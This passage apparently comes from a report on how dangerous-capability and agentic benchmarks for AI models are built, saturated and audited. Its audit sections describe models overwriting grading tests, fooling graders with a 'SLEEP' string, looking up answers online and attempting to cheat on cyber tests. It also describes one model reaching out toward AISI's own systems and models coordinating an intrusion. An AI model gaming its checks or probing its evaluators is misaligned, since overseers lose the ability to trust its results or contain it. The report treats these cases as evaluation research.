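They also expected variety itself to force an agent to learn something general, and that is still in doubt. RLVE found steady gains from adding environments, while Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of environments mattered more than their number. Nobody has trained both pretrained agents and agents without pretraining on the same large collection of environments with the same computing budget, so we can't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of scale and better task design. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of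 more than 10% of its pretraining cost on the later stages of training.

Agents may also depend on features that all their training environments share. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers who vary the tasks and environments often keep the same scaffold, and proposes varying the scaffold too. The General Video Game AI competition had a similar weakness, because even its secret games all ran on one engine.

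### Why public scores cannot settle it

In the most obvious form of contamination, test questions and answers end up in the pretraining data. This can happen accidentally, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Games can leak less directly. Sokoban and Zelda have been popular for decades, so a language model tested on the GVGAI-LLM versions has probably been trained on a lot of text about how to play the original games.

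Test-like training is harder to detect, because a developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train on close copies. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the incentive to do this. A typical agent benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, which is enough for measurement but far too few for training, so developers try to generate more environments. The closer these are to the benchmark, the more the model's score on it will rise, whether or not the model improves at anything else.

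A fairly small amount of such training can raise test scores substantially. Mercor (2026), which sells training data and runs the APEX-Agents test of professional work, found that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks could nearly double a model's score on the test. That gain could come from learning the test's file layouts, tools and grading standards, so it doesn't show that the model became almost twice as capable at office work.

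The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is open to similar doubts. ARC Prize kept the semi-private games off the public site but published others in the same format, and by July 2026 its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a scaffold with a perfect score on the public ones. A developer could have used the public games as a model for thousands more. Astra's scores show that it can solve unseen games of this type, but ARC Prize's report on Astra does not cover the model's training data, so Astra may have practised on similar games.

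Researchers can tell general improvement from practice only if they know what the model trained on and test it on tasks with different tools, formats and graders. DeepSeek's comparison came close to this because the company controlled the training and could leave out whole categories of environment. Outsiders who see only a finished model and its scores cannot do the same.

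## What present dangerous-capability suites contain and leave out

Training on tasks that resemble the test can inflate a model's score. In safety testing, that error at least tends to make a developer more careful. A low score on tasks that miss the real danger is worse, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

Cyberattack suites are the largest and most varied. By the end of 2026 the strongest models had solved several of them completely, and automated tests of AI research were also becoming too easy for these models. Developers still run these tests, but they now base some of their most important judgements on staff opinion, expert review and trials on real software.

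### Cyberattack

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench collects 40 of them from four competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 challenges the company ran, in all ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers the suite informative about the strongest models.

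CyberGym uses real open-source software. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks on the first try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also built a test from crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model had to turn a crash into an attack that copied a secret file, and it got half credit for partial control. The test ran five trials on each of 50 crash categories, but Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs in almost every successful run, so the 250 trials were much less varied than they appear. When Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did best, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before, apparently because it had been spending its time on those two promising bugs and could not exploit them.

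Real attacks take many steps across several machines. To test whether models can carry them out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. In its first, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company's network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the scoring groups the steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still earns partial credit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model finished in six of ten.

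AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows their ability, not what the public could get them to do.

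*RangeFactory* (2026) builds cyber ranges in bulk. It combines 287 attack chains with four versions of the surrounding network to make RangeBench, a set of 1,148 ranges.

| Suite | Size | What the model has to do | Strong result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 challenges | Retrieve a flag | 100% of the 35 tested, Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks | Reproduce a known flaw | 83%, Mythos Preview |
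| AISI's narrow suite | 95 tasks | Find and exploit a weakness | About 70% of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview |
| The Last Ones | One company network | Steal protected data | 6 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview |
| Cooling Tower | One industrial network | Complete the attack | 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | One better-secured network | Complete the attack | Every completed run, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
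| RangeBench | 1,148 networks | Complete a chain of attacks | Just over half, best of four models |

The size and expert-level scores of AISI's narrow suite come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### AI research and self-replication

Evaluators test whether models can do AI research because a model that speeds up AI development could help build a stronger successor, which could then speed it up further. RE-Bench, from the non-profit evaluator METR, sets seven open-ended machine-learning problems and compares the model's results with those of human experts who worked for eight hours. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past contests from the data-science website Kaggle and compares the model's entries with the human leaderboards. PaperBench, also from OpenAI, has the model reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, and a second language model grades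 the work against a detailed rubric.

The worry about self-replication is that a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI's RepliBench has 65 tasks, which cover obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), setting up a copy and keeping it running. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the problem similarly, into locating the agent's files, retrieving the weights, copying files between machines, deploying the copy and using the command line. It combines the success rates on these sub-tasks into one estimate.

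Neither approach requires a model to escape, which is a good reason to use them, but the combined estimate depends on whether failures at different steps are correlated. Suppose a model succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, it completes the whole chain about 33% of the time. If the same attempts tend to fail at every step, the figure could be close to 80%. Testing the steps separately cannot show which figure is right.

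### Why biological tests rely on people

A program can check whether a model has broken into a computer, but not whether a novice with a model's help could produce a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that biological work still depends on materials and laboratory skill. In one study it cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed several stages of the work. A written test alone could have been misleading about how much the models helped.

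Developers therefore rely heavily on expert review and on uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model than without it. In one trial of Mythos Preview, biology PhD graduates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic also ran automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. Anthropic judged that the model could give specific information that could save even experts substantial time, and applied strong safeguards. The company relied mainly on the experts and the trials for the harder question of whether the model could help create new weapons far worse than past ones, and decided that it could not. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling the same judgement "much less clear" for its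 next model, Mythos 5.

### From a task score to a release decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress enough to fit roughly two years of it into one.

Until 2026 a set of research tasks helped rule this out. One asks the model to make a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work. These are the tasks without a simple maximum score, plus the compiler task, where the score is a pass rate:

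| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× for 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 for 40 hours |
| Language-model training speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× for 4–8 hours |
| Four-legged robot control score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 for 4 hours |
| Compiler, hard tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% for 40 hours |

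Mythos Preview's 399-fold speed-up is well past the 40-hour mark. Failing such tasks had been evidence that a model lacked abilities needed to automate research. After Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds". But passing doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold, because speeding up one kernel is much easier than replacing a research staff.

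The suite's earlier results also depended on elicitation. Opus 4.6 scored 190× with the standard scaffold, just short of the 200× that Anthropic equates with eight hours of work. With an experimental scaffold it scored 427×, which is above both the threshold for 40 hours of work and Mythos Preview's score.

Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the scaffold. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. The company's overall capability index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point chosen for the change in trend. After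 interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the rise to human research, whose details it did not publish.

The official in charge of the policy decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing research staff in daily work. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outside testers provided some support for it. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it tested its hypotheses poorly and did not finish. Still, the main evidence was the experience of Anthropic's own employees, which outsiders have little means of checking.

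Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release because, in testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for defensive work, and said that its scaling policy did not require this restriction. The kernel task score had little influence on the threshold judgement, which did not determine the release decision.

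In July 2026 Anthropic again used the comparison with research staff to judge that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. The cyber tests have changed as models improved. For its later model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on suites such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym as well as the Firefox test.

### Audits of coverage

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its code of practice names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well popular benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the code lists as relevant to these risks.

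They selected six benchmarks with 194,955 questions and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to label what each question tested. To check the labels, experts annotated a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
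| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large numbers overstate coverage. Most of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and were labeled that way because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues put coverage of manipulation at 88.2% and loss of control at 0.4%, but they got these figures by adding up labels, so a question with several labels is counted more than once.

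The audit covered six question-and-answer benchmarks and left out specialised suites such as Cybench and RepliBench, which were already available when the paper appeared. Its zeros therefore do not show that nobody tests for self-replication. They show that a developer could not meet the code's requirements with the usual public benchmarks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a more practical tool, which groups benchmark results by the code's risks and shows which benchmarks each score comes from.

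*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 agentic benchmarks by ten kinds of risk and by features such as environment realism and scoring method. Together the benchmarks cover most of the risks, but largely in simplified environments. They more often test how an agent responds to attacks and harmful requests than whether it causes trouble of its own accord.

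The researchers also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and used Kendall's $W$ to measure how far the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, no better than chance. Since the four benchmarks cover three different risks, this may simply mean that a model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Either way, a good result on one benchmark is little reason to expect a good result on the rest. The audit covered tests of safe behaviour but not tests of capability, so its findings apply only indirectly to suites such as Cybench.

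The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real usefulness or risk. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the report attributes the gap to narrow tests, contaminated data and differences between testing and deployment. These problems can make a model look more capable than it is or leave important behaviour unexamined. They make conclusions less certain but are not evidence that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

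### How quickly suites stop separating models

A suite can also cover the right abilities and become too easy. Researchers from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best model's score $s_1$ with the fifth-best model's score $s_5$ on each. Their saturation index is

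$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test items and $SE$ estimates how much the gap between the scores could vary by chance. The index approaches 1 as that gap becomes small compared with the uncertainty. If the scores are 95% and 90% on a test of 100 items, the index is 0.83, which the researchers call high. With 2,500 items it is 0.40, because a larger test can measure the same gap more precisely.

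The researchers found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a joint analysis of many features, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but test size is partly predictive because the saturation formula includes it. The count of 29 also depends on how much weight the researchers chose to give test size. When they changed that weight, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their order changed little.

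The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and suggest that developers can still adapt to a private test once they know what its questions are like. That is plausible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy has no effect. Private tests can also saturate because models improve, as AISI's ranges did. Benchmarks written by experts saturated somewhat less than others of similar age.

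The index has a limitation for safety testing because it is high whenever the top models score alike, whether they all pass or all fail. Evaluators have some reason to think an ability is missing if all the models fail a cyber range, but not if they all pass, and they can't distinguish the two cases from the index alone. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that saturation on a flawed benchmark is the worst case, because people may wrongly believe a capability question is settled. They add that benchmark lists fixed in regulation may go out of date faster than officials can change them.

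Saturation has already caused confusion about cyber capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The two models therefore looked similar, even though the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

When AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but by design it understates what each one can do, so AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens in its ranges.

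### What the tasks rarely contain

Present suites contain few long tasks. The longest in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. METR's software tasks, which served a similar purpose, also had too few long ones. One weakness that Anthropic's staff listed in Mythos Preview was managing its own work on an ambiguous task for a week, which a suite of tasks lasting a few hours would hardly test.

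Cost is one reason for the shortage. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* said that larger tests use ever more computing power, while developers sometimes give them days instead of weeks before a release. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark from serious, unpublished security flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

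The suites also usually test one agent at a time. Li and colleagues treat harm from several agents working together as a separate risk, because tests of single agents cannot predict it. CSIS mentions a real case in which OpenAI's models used shared infrastructure to coordinate before they broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

Most suites also lack live opponents. In July 2026 AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders and defensive tools, and the ranges did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Such ranges can overstate how well a model would do against a company that watches its network. Zero Energy's stronger controls reduce the problem, but they block an attacker rather than respond to one. David Slater, whose company Armadin runs simulated attacks with AI, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover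 "the most bare bones fundamentals" of capability.

Goals are usually clear as well, such as finding a flag or reaching a database, and a program can check whether the model has met them. All four models in RangeBench did substantially better with guidance on which services to attack and which known flaws those services had. Even with this guidance, the best model failed on nearly half the ranges. Adding other machines to the network lowered success by about another 10 percentage points.

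Evaluators cannot safely include some of the realistic conditions that suites leave out. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls it introduced afterwards.

### The case for testing only the limiting steps

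CSIS argues that a capability is dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, so a test should concentrate on the constraint that holds a particular actor back. It does not need to reproduce everything an attacker might do. A state laboratory may already have the materials and expertise that a novice lacks, so the same model would help each with different things.

This can justify a narrow suite. Suppose an attack requires several steps, and that the model has to do all of them itself. Then

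$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \leq \min_i P(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds})$$

If a model can complete one essential step only 2% of the time, the whole attack can succeed at most 2% of the time, however good the model is at the other steps. Anthropic's research tasks, which did not cover all of AI research, were based on similar reasoning.

The argument is sound if evaluators have identified an essential step and got the model's best performance on it. The Cooling Tower range shows how easily they could misidentify that step. When Mythos Preview first failed the range, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence that it could not attack industrial equipment. Weeks later, a newer version of the model completed the range.

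The larger difficulty is that an attacker may not need the step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that people and autonomous systems may use routes that evaluators never considered. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models found routes through the network that AISI had not intended. A test of the steps in any one expected route could have missed them.

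## Audits of tasks, graders and transcripts

Broken tasks can make a suite's score wrong even when the suite tests the right ability at the right difficulty. Since 2025, auditors have checked several widely used agentic benchmarks task by task. They found faults in roughly a third of the tasks in one of the best-known benchmarks and roughly half in another. Some faults let an agent pass without doing the work, while others made it fail however capable it was. The second kind is more worrying for a rule-out claim, because a developer may mistake a broken task for a missing ability.

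### Two conditions for a valid task

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the designers want to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the attempt really solves the task. Each condition can fail in two directions:

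| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | A shortcut works without the ability | The task is impossible, for example because a tool is missing |
| Outcome validity fails | The grader accepts a wrong solution | The grader rejects a correct solution |

Universe broke the second condition whenever its network misread the score on the screen.

### What a score of 60% can mean

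Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound, 10 are impossible and 10 have a shortcut, and an agent passes 60. Let $u$ be the number of passes it got only by taking a shortcut, and $r$ the number of impossible tasks it would solve if someone repaired them. The number of tasks it could really solve is

$$a = 60 - u + r, \qquad 0 \leq u \leq 10, \quad 0 \leq r \leq 10$$

so its true ability is somewhere between 50% and 70%. If the evaluator had set a danger threshold at 65%, the score of 60% could not show which side of it the agent was on.

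Discarding the 20 faulty tasks gives a score between 62.5% and 75%, which is above the reported score. The impossible tasks contributed no passes and the shortcut tasks between zero and 10, so the agent passed 50 to 60 of the 80 sound tasks. An evaluator who has the result for each task can calculate the exact score. If the agent passed six of the shortcut tasks, for example, it passed 54 of the sound ones, or 67.5%. This figure is a fair estimate for the whole suite only if the auditors found every fault and the discarded tasks, without their faults, would have been about as hard as the rest.

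### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and added a third part on how benchmark makers report results. They surveyed 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and applied the full checklist to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

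An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that DeepSeek used. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In these tasks, the agent is supposed to talk to a simulated customer, look up bookings and follow a written policy. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, whether it correctly refused or did nothing. A competent agent also passes these tasks, by reading the policy and refusing, so its score is not necessarily inflated by 38 points.

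Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of other faults by experiment:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | The grader accepts signs of an attack that did not work | 33 points too high |
| KernelBench (programs for AI chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
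| WebArena (web tasks) | The grader accepts padded or empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace a test with one that always passes without knowing the password. The CVE-Bench grader checked the database log for a SLEEP command, because attackers use that command to extract information from a server's response time. An agent could pass by putting the word "SLEEP" anywhere in its query, even if the database never executed the command.

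The checklist also missed some problems. Cybench met every check on task validity, and the reviewers found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Four months later, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that models had cheated on both. Some had searched the internet for Cybench solutions, and others had looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. The reviewers had evidently checked whether an agent could reach the answers inside the test environment, but agents could also find them outside it.

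CAISI judged that models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs and a similar share of its SWE-bench Verified runs. The figure was 4.8% on its own version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was directly connected to safety decisions. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI explains that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of one risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

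Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real report about an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The model's fix has to pass hidden tests, including some that the developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair problems by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

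By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

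The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

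The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. It selected problems that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. The 59.4% figure therefore does not apply to the whole suite.

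GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. To look for more such contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

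The suite therefore both understated and overstated models' abilities, and the overstatement depended on what each model had seen in training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement, stopped reporting scores on the suite, and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers in groups of five judged 249 broken.

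If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, at least 10% of the tasks must be broken ones that it passed. Some of these have lenient tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, the tests required the agent to reproduce a bug that the project's developers later fixed.

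### What transcripts add

A pass mark doesn't show how the agent got it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also examine the full record of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, and the grading. They demonstrated the method on the airline tasks in τ-bench, using records from 13 models.

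One audit of airline tasks looked for those that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models judged whether each failure was the agent's fault, and the auditors then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

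The researchers measured how consistently agents succeeded. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k}$$

which estimates the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score about 33% when $k$ is 5. The average for the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. This implies that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

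Part of the increase may have come from dropping tasks that were hard but fair, since the search began with tasks that agents usually failed. A separate review by researchers at Amazon gives some idea of the uncertainty. They flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, 20 of which were also on the list by Kirgis and colleagues, so at least one group objected to 29. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly all the faults on Kirgis and colleagues' list, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 other tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. An automated audit without human checks would therefore probably have discarded too many tasks.

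In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same consistency score, but the transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

In several of the other cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, scores were too low. A grader for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, was too strict about numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cyber test by 10%. AISI found that models sometimes refused a cyber task or quietly stopped working on it, which the grader recorded as a failure.

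Cheating is the main cause of errors in the other direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. Each model did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates count attempts, whereas CAISI's much lower figures count successes. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It could not rely on the models to report their own cheating.

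In one case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to get around the problem. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's success by an unexpected route can be misleading, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and the shortcut may not exist there. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether such a success is evidence of capability depends on the shortcut. A model that finds the flag on a blog has shown little hacking ability, but one that breaks into the grading system has shown a lot, even if the evaluators meant to test something else.

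### Repairs and rankings

Benchmark makers can reply that faults are repairable, and many have been diligent about repairing them. CVE-Bench's developers used the checklist to help correct theirs. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified problems that do not run reliably on its computers, but it notes that the suite's developers have fixed many such faults and that Anthropic now runs all 500 problems. OpenAI says AI models have made flaws easier to find.

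*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found four incorrect solutions that passed the tests in Terminal-Bench 2, a suite of command-line tasks, and all four faults remained in the next version. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them, succeeded in more than a fifth of the tasks. This shows how many graders can be exploited, but not how often models would exploit them without being told to.

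Another reply is that rankings often hold even when the scores are wrong. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites HumanEval, an older programming benchmark. Better tests lowered its scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, but the order of the models barely changed, and the few that swapped places had been nearly tied. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that in image recognition, too, rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracy does. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels in a difficult image test left the ranking largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means no change.

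Agentic leaderboards seem less stable. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were ranked incorrectly because of lenient tests. Entries near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so a small correction can reorder them.

The type of fault also matters, because an impossible task lowers every agent's score by the same amount, while a shortcut raises only the scores of agents that take it. In the example of the 100 tasks, an agent that scores 60 with ten shortcut passes has properly solved only 50. An agent that scores 55 without shortcuts ranks lower, even though it solved more tasks. AISI's results suggest that models differ in how often they take shortcuts, since the highest rate of attempted cheating was nearly twice the lowest.

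Even a correct ranking of models would not be enough for safety decisions. A company choosing a coding assistant mostly needs to know which model is best, but a rule-out claim depends on whether a model falls below a fixed level of ability. If impossible tasks lower every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a model may appear to fall below that level when it doesn't.

### Sound tasks that measure the wrong thing

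An auditor can confirm that every task is solvable and every grade is correct without learning whether the tasks represent the ability that matters. Bean and colleagues examined this broader problem in a review of 445 benchmark articles. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions. About 39% chose at least some tasks because the data were readily available, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

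Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. GSM8K's makers also presented it as a way to study reasoning, which is a broader claim because a model may fail a problem by misreading the question or making an arithmetic error.

The review's percentages are approximate, since a second reviewer checked only 46 of the articles and the two reviewers' agreement was moderate. The review also covered only papers from major AI conferences, so it left out suites that companies released without peer review. Many dangerous-capability tests were released that way, and the review provides no evidence on whether they are better or worse than the tests it covered.

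Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to by comparing its scores with those from other benchmarks. The scores should agree with those from tests of the same ability, and agree less with those from tests of different abilities. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 AI benchmarks. For instance, if scores on a cyber suite followed scores on a mathematics exam as closely as they followed scores on other cyber suites, the suite might mostly be measuring general problem-solving, which checking its tasks one at a time would not reveal.

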